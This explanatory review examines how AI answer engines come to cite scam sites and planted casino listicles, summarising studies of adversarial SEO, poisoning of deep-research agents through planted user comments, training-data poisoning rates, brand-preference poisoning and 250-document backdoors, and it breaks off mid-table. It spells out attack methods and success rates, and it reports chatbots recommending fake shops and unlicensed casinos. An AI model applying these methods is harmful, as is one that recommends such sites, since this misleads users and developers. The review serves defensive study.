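A few studies counted how often AI systems linked to malicious pages. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports a June 2026 test in which the company asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to log in to the websites of large banks and retailers. The 2,905 answers contained 20,706 links. Malicious links appeared in 1.7% of the answers (about 49) and made up 0.28% of all links (about 58).

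The higher figure is the percentage of answers that contained at least one bad link. It exceeds the lower figure because an answer contained about seven links on average. The lower figure still includes some serious failures, such as a Copilot answer whose first link led to a fake login page for the bank Wells Fargo.

Netcraft's earlier research, from 2025, found that 34% of the websites in the answers didn't belong to the brand in the question. That figure covered every site the brand didn't control, including many unused addresses that a model had made up. The newer figure, 1.7%, covers live links under attackers' control, so the difference between the two doesn't show that the problem shrank.

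In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity five questions about each of 151 brands, such as where to buy the brand and whether it had regional websites. According to unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026), Podqi analysed 2,265 answers from each system, which would be three per question for each brand. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

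These percentages are higher than Netcraft's partly because Podqi counts more kinds of domains as risky. It classed 718 of the 4,437 domains in the answers as risky, of which 351 were suspected fakes and 367 were dead. A dead domain can't be used to steal card details unless someone buys it and opens a fake shop there.

An answer counted as risky even if the chatbot warned people about the site. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% presented it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% gave a warning. ChatGPT warned people in 24% of its risky answers, compared with 2% for Perplexity, according to Clubic's *Chatbots IA*. Some warnings were of little use. For example, ChatGPT told people that copies of Birkenstock sandals were common on cut-price marketplaces, then cited a dead domain with Birkenstock's name in it.

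The choice of questions strongly affected the results. Clubic reports that 16% of answers showed a risky site when Podqi asked for a brand's regional websites, compared with 6% when it asked where to buy the brand. The sample included streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy, and a different AI model classified the sites in each of the two rounds of testing. Podqi also had an interest in the outcome. Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas* (2026) notes that the company sells brand protection and that one of the brands it tested is a client.

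Infobae also mentions a larger test from July 2026, in which the firm Searchable asked the same three systems more than 72,000 questions about British retailers. About one in 15 of the answers that contained web addresses pointed to a dead link, a copy or a different business. Perplexity again did worst, at 10%, but Gemini did slightly worse than ChatGPT, at 5% against 4%. So Podqi's ranking may partly reflect its choice of brands and questions.

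### Why these figures don't measure hacked-site listicles

Netcraft's and Podqi's tests would not have shown whether ChatGPT cites the casino page on the lunch club's website, because neither included questions about where to gamble. Even if the page had appeared in their results, it might not have counted as harmful, because the lunch club is a real organisation, its website doesn't imitate a bank or a shop, and the casino page doesn't ask for a password.

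Most of the harmful sites in these two tests were probably also of a different kind. Netcraft's examples are addresses that imitate a brand, such as a misspelled Wells Fargo domain, which an attacker can register without hacking a website. Podqi's definition includes old brand addresses that someone else has re-registered, so its total may include some repurposed expired domains, but the published figures don't separate them. Neither company reports how many of its harmful links led to hacked sites.

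In a broader count, *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) examined 125,555 different domains that AI and conventional search engines had returned, and found that 439 of them, about 0.35%, were labeled malicious. The shares for the conventional versions of Bing and Google were 0.42% and 0.23%. Conventional search results contain malicious sites too, so a low percentage for a chatbot may be no worse than Bing's. But the count would include the lunch club's domain only if someone had already reported it as malicious.

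Some tests have asked AI assistants relevant questions about gambling, but they counted the casinos named in the answers instead of the pages behind them. *Dutch Study Finds All 10 AI Assistants Named Unlicensed Casinos* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a test in which the operator of a Dutch quality mark for gambling affiliates (websites that send players to casinos) put nine questions to ten AI assistants. All ten named a casino without a Dutch licence at least once, and three listed such casinos as legal. Investigate Europe's *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* found chatbots praising casinos registered in places such as Curaçao. In Spain, Grok described their bonuses as very generous. Answers like that could come from a planted listicle, a casino's own advertising or an ordinary review site.

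Even a low success rate could produce many cases. Netcraft mentions a Fudan University study in which AI search engines filtered out 99.78% of traditional search-spam attacks. At that rate, AI systems would still pick up 44 of every 20,000 spam pages. This may be why Brockbank could find several examples in one industry while broad tests find few harmful links. However, nobody has checked whether that filtering rate applies to casino pages on hacked sites.

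As of November 2026, no published study appears to have measured how often AI systems cite listicles on hacked websites. To measure this, researchers would need to choose a large set of recommendation questions in advance, ask each one many times and save every page the answers cited. They would then have to ask the owners of the suspicious sites, such as the attorney, the coalition and the summer camp, whether they had agreed to publish a casino ranking.

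## Why answer engines select and repeat ranked lists

ChatGPT cites many ranked lists, including some in which a company ranks itself first. Anyone can publish such a list on their own website, so hacking another site to influence chatbots makes sense only if the list gets cited more often there.

Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software, examined ChatGPT's answers to 750 questions about software, products and marketing agencies (Allsopp, 2025, *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?*). Blog posts listing the "best" options made up 43.8% of the 26,283 web addresses that ChatGPT cited.

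That share is probably high because most of the questions were requests such as "best project management software", and a page called "The best project management software" is the obvious match. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that lists made up 16.6% of 2 million ChatGPT citations, with a sharp fall in January 2026. Lists are also common in ordinary search results. Allsopp ran 250 Google searches for software, and 169 returned a list whose publisher had put itself first. ChatGPT may cite lists mainly because its searches return so many of them.

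Companies' rankings of themselves are a useful comparison for planted pages because companies publish them on their own websites, without hacking anyone else's. In 34% of the software questions, ChatGPT cited a "best" list published by a company that it also recommended. The figure was 17.2% for agencies and 4% for products. One list it cited, Asana's ranking of project management tools, put Asana first. ChatGPT can therefore cite a ranking despite an obvious conflict of interest, and it might cite a casino's own ranking too.

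A high place on a list may also help a brand get recommended. Allsopp checked 750 cited lists by hand and found that the brands ChatGPT recommended tended to be near the top. The pattern was weaker in lists with at least ten entries, and he acknowledges that brands on short lists can't rank far down. Popular brands probably also top more lists and get more recommendations regardless of where they are listed. He concludes that software companies and agencies should publish lists that promote themselves. His company stands to benefit from this advice because it sells tools for tracking the results.

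### What could favour a list

Five features could help a listicle get from a search into an answer, but the evidence for them varies widely. In the table, "tested" means researchers changed the feature and measured the effect. "Correlational" means they only compared pages that already differed, and "conjectured" means the idea is plausible but none of the studies below has isolated the effect.

| Feature | Where it could help | Evidence |
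|---|---|---|
| Wording that matches the question | Search and ranking | Tested on several systems, but only correlational for ChatGPT |
| A trusted host | Search and ranking | Correlational, and mixed for lists |
| A recent date | Search and ranking | Correlational, and mixed |
| A format that is easy to excerpt | Ranking and writing the answer | Tested for short paragraphs, conjectured for lists |
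| Few competing pages | Every step | Conjectured |

### Wording and format

The title "The 10 best online casinos" nearly repeats the question a user might ask. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) tested how much such repetition helps. Inserting the query once at the beginning of passages that a search program had ranked fifth often moved them to first place. The paper also tested this with random passages and scrambled words. On a set of financial questions, the success rate ranged from 0.8% to 99%, depending on the setting. Ranking programs therefore differ widely in how vulnerable they are to this technique.

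Matching wording also worked on early AI search engines. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) got Bing and Perplexity to promote chosen pages over their competitors. Some of the pages contained instructions to the model, while others made persuasive claims. The researchers also confirmed an earlier finding that text close to the user's query influences models most. If people ask for "the best and cheapest smartphone", for example, a shop that claims to sell exactly that is likely to get recommended, even if the claim is false. These engines have changed a lot since 2024, so a trick's success then is weak evidence that it would work now. Honest site owners also match their wording to what people search for, so a matching title is no sign of manipulation.

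Chen, Hong and colleagues at Fudan University (2026) tested wording and format together in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*. (This is a different Chen from the one in Chen and Koudas.) They created 450 small websites, each promoting a different invented brand of the same type of product, and divided them into nine groups of 50. One group had plain pages. In another, the pages repeated search queries that an engine might generate, and in a third, the paragraphs were half as long. The researchers then asked AI search engines to recommend a product from these sites.

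Pages with short paragraphs did best on most engines. Of the test pages that Perplexity retrieved, 28% had short paragraphs, 20% were stuffed with queries, and 7% were plain. But pages with short paragraphs did worse than plain ones on Storm, an open-source research tool, and stuffed pages did worse than plain ones on Perplexica, another such tool. Rewriting a page as questions and answers made little difference on most engines.

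These results suggest that a listicle's format helps, since it consists of short, separate entries. However, the researchers shortened paragraphs and didn't compare a numbered list with the same recommendations in continuous prose. They also found that pages that ranked higher on AI engines than on Google had text broken into about 19% more pieces, but those pages also had more images and videos, among other differences.

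For ChatGPT, the evidence on wording is correlational. Ahrefs' *Why ChatGPT Cites One Page Over Another (Study of 1.4M Prompts)* (2026) scores how close the titles of retrieved pages were in meaning to the user's question, with 1 as a perfect match. Titles of pages that ChatGPT cited averaged 0.602, while those of pages it retrieved but didn't cite averaged 0.484. Cited titles scored higher, at 0.656, against the queries ChatGPT wrote for itself, but that figure takes the best match among several queries, which would raise it anyway.

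About 68% of the uncited pages were Reddit threads, most of which ChatGPT seems to receive through a separate feed and almost never cites. Ahrefs therefore repeated the comparison using only ordinary search results, and the titles of cited pages were still clearly closer to the question. But Ahrefs can't see how ChatGPT judges relevance, so it scored the titles with publicly available models.

An advantage in a test may also disappear when everybody uses the same trick. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) criticises earlier work on getting pages into AI answers because some tests had a single publisher optimising its pages, and one method required the publisher to know the user's query in advance. Thousands of casino pages already have "best online casinos" in their titles, so the lunch club's page needs those words to compete, but they probably don't put it ahead.

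### A trusted host and a recent date

Brockbank attributes ChatGPT's choice of the casino pages to the reputation of their web addresses and also points to their recent dates. Other data offers some support for both explanations but doesn't prove either.

Ahrefs rates each domain from 0 to 100 based on links from other websites. According to its *67% of ChatGPT’s Top 1,000 Citations Are Off-Limits to Marketers*, the pages that ChatGPT cited most were on domains with a median rating of 90. The pages themselves had a median rating of only 6 on its scale for single pages, and Ahrefs concludes that the site's authority matters but the page's doesn't. This fits the idea that a planted page benefits from its host, because a planted page on a respected site would also have a low page rating. However, half of the cited pages had links from at least 70 other domains, which a new page wouldn't have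 unless someone had bought links to it.

Big websites also get cited often partly because they have many pages. In Ahrefs' *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (2026), the last six sites in the ranking have domain ratings between 89 and 95, and ChatGPT cited between 4,623 and 20,495 different pages from each. These sites may have earned both their ratings and their citations by publishing useful pages. The lunch club is very different from these sites, since a local charity's domain might have a rating of 15.

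Chen and colleagues at Fudan found that ChatGPT's share of links to highly ranked domains was nearly 50% higher than Google's. They warn that this tendency could make hacked sites with high rankings more dangerous. Their worry is reasonable, but they didn't test it with a hacked site.

Recommendation lists seem to depend less on a trusted host. Allsopp found that 35% of 3,000 "best" lists that ChatGPT had cited were on domains with low authority. He considered many of these sites highly questionable, and some seemed to exist only to get links or citations. If lists on such sites are cited this easily, hacking a charity's website to host one may add little. However, the other 65% were on stronger domains, and Allsopp doesn't report how many lists on weak domains ChatGPT did not cite.

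The data on dates have the same problem. Of 1,100 cited lists with a clear date, 79.1% had been published or updated in 2025, the year of the study, and 26% within the previous two months. But publishers update "best" lists constantly, and Allsopp didn't check how recent the uncited lists were, so these figures don't show whether answer engines prefer new pages.

Ahrefs found that, among the pages ChatGPT retrieved through ordinary search, the cited ones were older than the uncited ones, with a median age of about 500 days. The cited pages were newer only among news articles. An earlier Ahrefs study had found that ChatGPT cited pages that were on average 458 days newer than Google's ordinary results. A recent date might therefore help a page get retrieved without helping it get cited.

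Even that conclusion is uncertain, because ChatGPT cited 88% of the pages from ordinary search in Ahrefs's data, so the uncited pages are a small and possibly unusual group. Chen and Koudas, by contrast, found that it cited only 3 of the 26 pages it consulted. The two studies used different versions of ChatGPT and may have counted citations differently. Until somebody explains the difference, it's hard to tell how much selection happens after retrieval.

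### The hot-dog test

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain used a ranked list to invent a hot-dog-eating title for himself. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* gives the page's title as "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". Germain told Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he put the page on his personal website and had started looking into the subject after a tip.

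A web page ranking hot dog eaters took its writer 20 minutes to create, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). He put himself first and cited a nonexistent "2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship". He invented some of his rivals, and the others were real journalists who had agreed to appear. Within a day, Google's systems and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude wasn't fooled.

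The test shows that a single page can get a false ranking into an AI answer. Because the championship was invented, the systems can't have learned about it anywhere else. The test needed no hacking, old domain or network of supporting sites.

However, Germain had almost no competition. Gizmodo points out that Google's data on searches for the topic is a flat line. An engine searching for the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists would have found his page and very little else, so it could only repeat his claim or give no answer. An engine asked for the best online casino can choose from thousands of pages. A question about casinos in one small town might be closer to the hot-dog case, but that's a guess.

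Germain's page also had most of the other features in the table. It was new, it was a list, and its title matched the question. It was on the website of a real technology journalist, which an engine might reasonably treat as a reliable source on technology journalists. Germain published only one version of the page, so the test can't show which of these features mattered.

### Text added to pages that engines already use

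An intruder can also change a page that answer engines already read. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies this with user posts on sites such as Reddit, where anyone can comment. Deep-research agents are AI systems that run many searches on a question and write a long report with sources.

The three Cornell Tech researchers gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the URLs the agents retrieved were on sites with user posts, and they retrieved some pages repeatedly. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different questions that compared products. A comment on a page like that could affect the answers to many questions, even if the commenter can't predict how people will phrase them.

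The researchers wrote software that intercepted the agents' search results, so they didn't post anything on the real web. The software acted only when an agent's search returned a chosen page, extending that page's short description with about 13 words that promoted something fictitious. For a question about Mexican food near Austin, they added a line about a restaurant called Sol Azteca to the description of a Reddit page. Co-STORM's report then described Sol Azteca as "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit page.

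They measured how often the search returned the altered page and, when it did, how often the report named the fictitious product or business. The overall success rate is the product of the two, which for Co-STORM is 60.6% × 50.6%, or about 30.7%.

| Agent | Search returned the altered page | Report named the fictitious item, if the page was returned | Report named it, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
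| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's opening summary misleadingly gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cited the planted text. Those figures, from the middle column, exclude every run in which the search missed the page. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports named the fictitious item.

In a second version, the agents received whole Reddit threads, three of which ended with about 130 planted words each. The planted text was at most 4% of what the agents read, yet 18–31% of all reports named the fictitious item. Long threads of genuine comments therefore gave only limited protection.

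The topic also mattered. When the search returned the altered page, a fictitious roadside-assistance service appeared in 45–100% of reports, depending on the agent, and a fictitious cryptocurrency investment appeared in 0–30%. The researchers suspect that models are more sceptical about an unknown cryptocurrency. If so, models might also be more sceptical about an unknown casino, but the researchers didn't test gambling.

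After the researchers released a draft of the paper, the moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements said they were already seeing such attempts and changed their rules. The researchers then ran 460 questions about supplements through Co-STORM with a planted recommendation for a compound that doesn't exist. The agent recommended it in 10% of the reports. The rate was lower mainly because its searches returned an altered page only 21.5% of the time.

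These results don't carry over directly to commercial products. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, to write their reports. The researchers also picked their target pages from the agents' own searches, an advantage a spammer might not have. Moderators might also delete a planted comment before a search engine indexes it. The researchers couldn't test OpenAI's or Google's deep-research products without putting false text on the live web, so they only counted those products' citations. About 12% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research led to user posts, compared with 0.4% (3 of 748) for OpenAI's.

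For hacked sites, the study is most relevant when an intruder edits a page that people already find useful, as happened to Chris Brogan's blog post, because the added text benefits from the page's existing ranking. The lunch club's casino page is new and has to rank by itself, so the Cornell figures don't show how often it would succeed. The researchers also note that blocking Reddit and similar platforms would do nothing about hacked sites.

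### How many sources can outsiders write on?

*Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary AI search instead of deep research. It collected 4,200 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to 280 questions about Japanese and US politics, and classified each cited source by how hard it would be for an outsider to publish there.

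About 30% of the citations were to sources where anyone can publish after registering, such as Reddit, X or a personal blog. Political parties' own websites accounted for 60–65% of citations in Japan but only 25–45% in the United States, so the share of sources that are easy to publish on may differ a lot between countries and subjects. The study has no figures for shopping or gambling.

The answers also followed the easily accessible sources less closely than the others, so an engine may cite a Reddit thread but use little of it. Mochizuki and colleagues didn't plant any text or look for planted text, so their 30% measures how exposed the engines are, not how many attacks succeeded.

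Their method would probably underestimate the danger from hacked sites. It classifies a source by its publisher, on the assumption that outsiders can't easily publish under that publisher's name. A page on a university's website would count as hard to plant, even if the university had left an upload form open to everyone or someone had stolen an administrator's password.

### Do answer engines filter out most spam?

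Netcraft accurately quotes the Fudan study as finding that AI search engines block 99.78% of traditional search spam. This is the best evidence against these concerns, but the figure is an average over very different systems, and part of it has little to do with recognising spam.

Chen and colleagues collected 1,000 pairs of a search query and a spam page that Google had returned for it. They put each query to nine AI search engines three times and checked whether the answer listed the spam page as a source. On average, the engines didn't search in 15.7% of attempts. When they did search, they missed the spam page 98.2% of the time, and when they found it, they left it out of the final sources 85.2% of the time. Combined, these averages imply that the spam page was not listed as a source in 99.78% of attempts.

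ChatGPT let no spam page through, but it searched for only 24.2% of the queries. It refused some of the others on safety grounds, but more often it treated the query as a statement and answered from memory. By the paper's figures, Perplexity let through about 0.6% of the spam pages and Komo, a much smaller service, about 1.6%. Komo did worst on pages that mixed copied legitimate text with illicit promotion, letting through about 4.5% of them.

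Much of the protection came from the engines rewriting the query. When the researchers entered the rewritten queries into Google, about 98% of them no longer returned the original spam page. Rewriting helps against a page built around one odd phrase, but it's probably much less effective against a page about "the best online casinos", which would still match most ways of asking the question.

One of the five types of spam in the sample exploited weaknesses in respected websites, and the engines blocked 99.96% of it. But those websites only forwarded visitors to another site, whereas the lunch club's site has a ranking of its own for a model to read. The researchers used older models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5, so the rate for current models may be higher or lower.

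Netcraft also claims that methods designed for AI search double the rate at which manipulated content reaches answers, but the paper doesn't support this wording. The doubling comes from the contest between the 450 test websites, in which the researchers told the engines to search only those sites and recommend only products from them. Every recommendation therefore came from a test page, and the percentages are each group's share of those recommendations. They don't measure how often such a page would beat genuine pages on the open web.

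The doubling also didn't happen on every engine, and the contest excluded ChatGPT and Gemini because their models refused to open the pages. So short paragraphs and matching queries can help a page beat similar pages, at least on some engines. The two figures can't be combined to conclude that tailored spam gets through 0.44% of the time instead of 0.22%.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compared the same list on a trusted website and on an unknown one. Chen and colleagues kept all their test sites under one domain, so the host's reputation never varied. The Cornell researchers used only pages that the agents had already retrieved. Ahrefs compared sites that differed in age, size, subject and quality as well as reputation. The value of a hacked site to someone who wants to influence chatbots is therefore still unknown.

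Researchers could measure how much answer engines favor lists on established websites, and they wouldn't need to hack anything. They could ask the owners of some established sites for permission to publish a harmless list, such as a ranking of invented garden glove brands, and put a matching list on newly registered domains. The lists would need the same format, date and number of links. Each host's list would have a different invented winner, so that researchers could trace a name in an answer to one page. Halfway through, they would swap the lists in case one brand had a more convincing name.

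They would then ask several answer engines the same questions many times, and count separately how often the engines retrieved each page, cited it and named its winner. If both kinds of host did equally well, a spammer trying to influence chatbots would gain little by breaking into a charity's website. Including some repurposed expired domains would also show whether a site's old reputation still helps after its original owner has gone.

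## Whether planted pages enter training data and change a model

As of November 2026, nobody appears to have shown that a released model learned to prefer a casino, or any other business, from a listicle on a hacked website. But spam does get into training corpora, and repeated praise for a brand can shift the preferences of small models that researchers train to test this effect.

To show that the lunch club's casino page entered a model's training data and changed the model, someone would have to find the page in the training corpus, ask the model about casinos with its search switched off, and compare its answers with those of a second model trained on the same corpus without the page. Outsiders can't do this for ChatGPT because OpenAI doesn't publish its corpus. They could at least search the public corpora for known planted pages, but nobody seems to have published such a search.

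### From a crawl to a corpus

The casino page first has to get into a crawl. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) lists nine public corpora that come directly from Common Crawl and points out that no later step can recover an address the crawler never fetched. Common Crawl may miss the casino text if no other site links to the page or if the intruder cloaks it.

Most of what the crawler collects never reaches a model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, says its developers started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. They removed about 1% because the page's address contained a banned word. All their simple rules together, including one against pages with fewer than five sentences, removed 76%, and a filter for English removed another 2.5%.

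Olmo 3's crawl data ends in late 2024. The casino pages that ChatGPT cited, according to James Brockbank's 2025 report, were too new to be included, if their dates were genuine.

Gambling spam still gets into training data. A language model reads text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and very common sequences get their own token. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that 27.7% of GPT-4o's longer Chinese tokens referred to online gambling. They also looked at a page from a Chinese news site in mC4, a public training corpus. It had ordinary news in the middle and spam at the top and bottom, with one gambling phrase repeated 67 times. The spam resembles the text intruders insert on hacked sites, but the researchers don't say how it got there, and the site may have sold the space.

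GPT-4o seems to have learned surprisingly little from this spam. It explained 88% of normal Chinese tokens correctly, but only 43.7% of the polluted ones, which include pornography as well as gambling. The researchers suspect that the phrases were common in the first stage of training and missing from later stages. They didn't ask GPT-4o to recommend a casino, so their results show that gambling spam was common in the data, but not which casino the model would recommend.

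*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also reports finding a whole junk page in FineWeb, a released corpus built from Common Crawl. The page came from a crawler trap, a program that some website owners run to waste AI crawlers' time with endless generated pages, so no hacking was involved. When the researchers put trap pages through public filtering software, 16.4% passed, and 91.9% passed after a trivial change to the punctuation. These filters mostly check a text's form, so they can pass a page that is complete nonsense.

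### The HALFLIFE estimate

Graf and colleagues made the most careful estimate of how often planted text survives, using their HALFLIFE method on user comments.

They scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found signs of a comment section on 3.4%. They didn't post anything on the live web. Instead, they took saved copies of the pages and replaced real comments with short planted texts of about 38 words. The software that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of these. They then applied the filters for Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed. Multiplying the three gives the chance that a planted comment reaches the corpus, starting from a random page:

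0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

(The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) At that rate, getting 250 documents into the corpus takes about 186,000 attempts.

Each page the spammer tries counts as an "attempt" here, including the nearly 97% that have no comment section. A spammer who skips those would have to post only about 6,300 comments. But many comment sections require an account. In a separate count in the paper's appendix, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, let people post without one. If comments on those pages survive at the same rate, a spammer without accounts would still post about 6,300, but would have to look through about 820,000 pages to find enough that accept them.

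To affect 0.13% of Common Crawl, someone would have to post on every page in it that has a comment section. Graf and colleagues argue that 0.13% is a lot, because Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, but this comparison is a bit misleading given how many pages someone would have to post on.

The estimate is also based on one set of filters. The researchers acknowledge that other developers' filters may give different results, and that the large AI companies' own crawlers may not collect the same pages as Common Crawl.

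### Why a casino page needs its own estimate

The 0.13% figure doesn't apply directly to hacked sites, because almost every part of the calculation changes when the planted text is a whole page.

| Step | Comment under an article | Casino page on a hacked site |
|---|---|---|
| Getting text onto the page | Possible on 3.4% of pages | Already done |
| Getting the page into the crawl | Already done, because the sample came from Common Crawl | Unknown |
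| Text extraction | 71.9% survive | Probably high for an ordinary article, unknown for hidden text |
| Rules on addresses, length and repetition | 28.8% pass | Unknown, and "casino" in the address may match a banned word |
| English filter | 40.4% pass | Nearly all English pages should pass |
| Quality filter | 47.1% pass, with an article to help | Unknown, with no article to help |

Some of these changes favour the spammer. For one, the factor of 0.034 no longer applies. The English filter also removed about 60% of the comment pages that reached it, presumably because much of the web is in other languages. If English casino pages did as well as comment pages on the other two filters, about 13.6% of them would pass all three, instead of 5.5%.

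But there's little reason to expect the same results on those other filters. A 38-word comment is a small part of a page, and the filters score the page as a whole. When Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place, 7.2% of pages passed, so the planted text made only a modest difference. The casino page consists entirely of planted text, so the filters would score only that text.

Hacking a respected website probably helps less with getting a page into training data than with ranking it in search. The quality filter in Dolma 3 scores the page's text against a threshold for its topic, so the site's reputation doesn't affect the score. A respected domain could still help the page avoid a blocklist of known gambling domains, and Common Crawl may visit a well-linked site more often.

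Copying the same listicle onto thousands of hacked sites may also achieve little, because developers remove near-identical documents from training data. Comments mostly avoid this problem, since each one sits below a different article. A spammer using hacked sites would need a different version of the ranking for each site, but a chatbot can now write these easily.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini, claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, while gibberish survived in 1.2%. Rewriting is therefore less likely to remove a fluent recommendation than the strange text used in many poisoning experiments.

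A researcher could fill in much of the right-hand column with fairly little work by collecting a few hundred confirmed planted pages and counting how many pass the Dolma 3 filters, which are public.

### Expired domains in training data

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how expired domains can be used to tamper with collections of captioned images. Many of these collections contain only captions and web addresses, so anyone training on them has to download the images from those addresses. If a domain has expired, its new owner can put a different image at the old address.

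The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large collections. They then bought some of the domains that had hosted the images, served no images, and recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two collections for signs of earlier poisoning of this kind and found none.

Common Crawl, by contrast, stores the page itself, so whoever bought the old address of the arts charity NVA can't change a copy saved in 2016. They can only affect later crawls, and their new pages have to pass the same filters as any others. The $60 figure sometimes given as the price of poisoning a language model therefore doesn't apply to casino listicles.

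Carlini and colleagues did not study hacked websites, and said only that hacking would make their attacks more successful. They also considered Wikipedia, which releases copies of its articles on a known schedule. They estimated that someone could alter 6.5% of its English articles just before they are copied, leaving editors too little time to undo the changes first.

### Whether repeated praise changes a preference

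In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether planted text in a training corpus changes what a model prefers. They trained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 100 billion tokens each. In one version, 0.1% of those tokens came from invented conversations in which an assistant always preferred one product to its rival, such as HP printers to Epson ones.

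The models still favoured the promoted products after the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. This is the best evidence that planted recommendations can have a lasting effect. But 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, an enormous amount of planted text. The researchers tested a rate of 0.001% only for a different attack, in which a secret phrase makes the model produce gibberish, so that test doesn't show that 0.001% is enough to promote a product.

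They argue that 0.1% is within reach, because Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of their corpus and someone could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, which works out at roughly 0.27% of the corpus. This argument has aged badly. With Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the same calculation gives about 0.004%. (One share counts tokens and the other documents, so the comparison is rough.)

Graf and colleagues repeated the experiment with less planted text, which was also more natural. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used the planted texts to promote Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. These texts made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the training tokens. The researchers measured the effect by checking whether the model gave a higher probability to a sentence that favoured the promoted company than to the same sentence with the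 names swapped.

Without planted text, the largest model favoured the chosen companies in 52.5% of comparisons, close to chance. At the 0.1% rate, it favoured them in 71.5%, a rise of 19.0 points. After instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example conversations how to answer requests, the rise was only 2.6 points. In the smallest model, tuning cut the rise from 18.6 points to 7.4, so it removed more of the effect in larger models.

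A rise of 2.6 points could partly be noise, since each pair of companies had only 20 test comparisons. But preference rose at least slightly for every combination of size and rate, so there was probably a small effect.

Those results are for planted texts written as conversations between a user and an assistant, like the material used in instruction tuning. When the researchers removed the speaker labels, the largest model rose 18.2 points before tuning and fell 0.3 points after it. Of the formats they tested, unlabelled text is the closest to a casino listicle, so tuning might remove a listicle's effect entirely.

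It is too early to conclude that listicles are harmless. Commercial models are far larger than 1.3 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues found a lasting effect in a 7-billion-parameter model in 2024, although they used conversational text. The companies in these tests are also very famous. Boeing appears in countless ordinary documents, but planted pages might make up most of a model's training text about an obscure casino, which could make the model's responses about that casino much easier to change. Nobody has tested this. Preferring one of two named companies is also different from naming a casino unprompted, which would matter more to a casino owner.

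### Why 250 documents is the wrong threshold

People who warn about poisoned training data often mention the number 250. It comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at institutions including the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic.

The researchers trained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The aim was to create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when someone uses the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. The researchers concluded that the number of poisoned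 documents matters, rather than their share of the data.

This result means that a huge corpus doesn't necessarily dilute an attack. But a backdoor is much easier to teach than a brand preference. A backdoor's trigger is a phrase that ordinary text hardly ever contains, so the model has nothing to unlearn about it. A casino's planted pages have to compete with its rivals' pages, some of them also planted. The casino also needs the model to recommend it in response to ordinary questions that don't contain a trigger.

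Souly and colleagues also say they didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) wrongly cites their study as showing that such behaviour survives later tuning.

The lowest dose in the preference experiment by Graf and colleagues, 0.001% of the training data, gives a better sense of scale. They trained their largest model on about 52 billion tokens (about 40 per parameter), so that dose was about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,400 planted texts of about 50 tokens each, compared with 250 for the backdoor.

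Most of that difference comes from length. The backdoor documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, almost as many as the 10,400 short texts. Despite the similar token counts, the backdoor documents made models output gibberish on command, while the short texts moved a preference by 2.3 points after tuning.

| Experiment | Amount of planted text | Effect before later training | Effect after later training |
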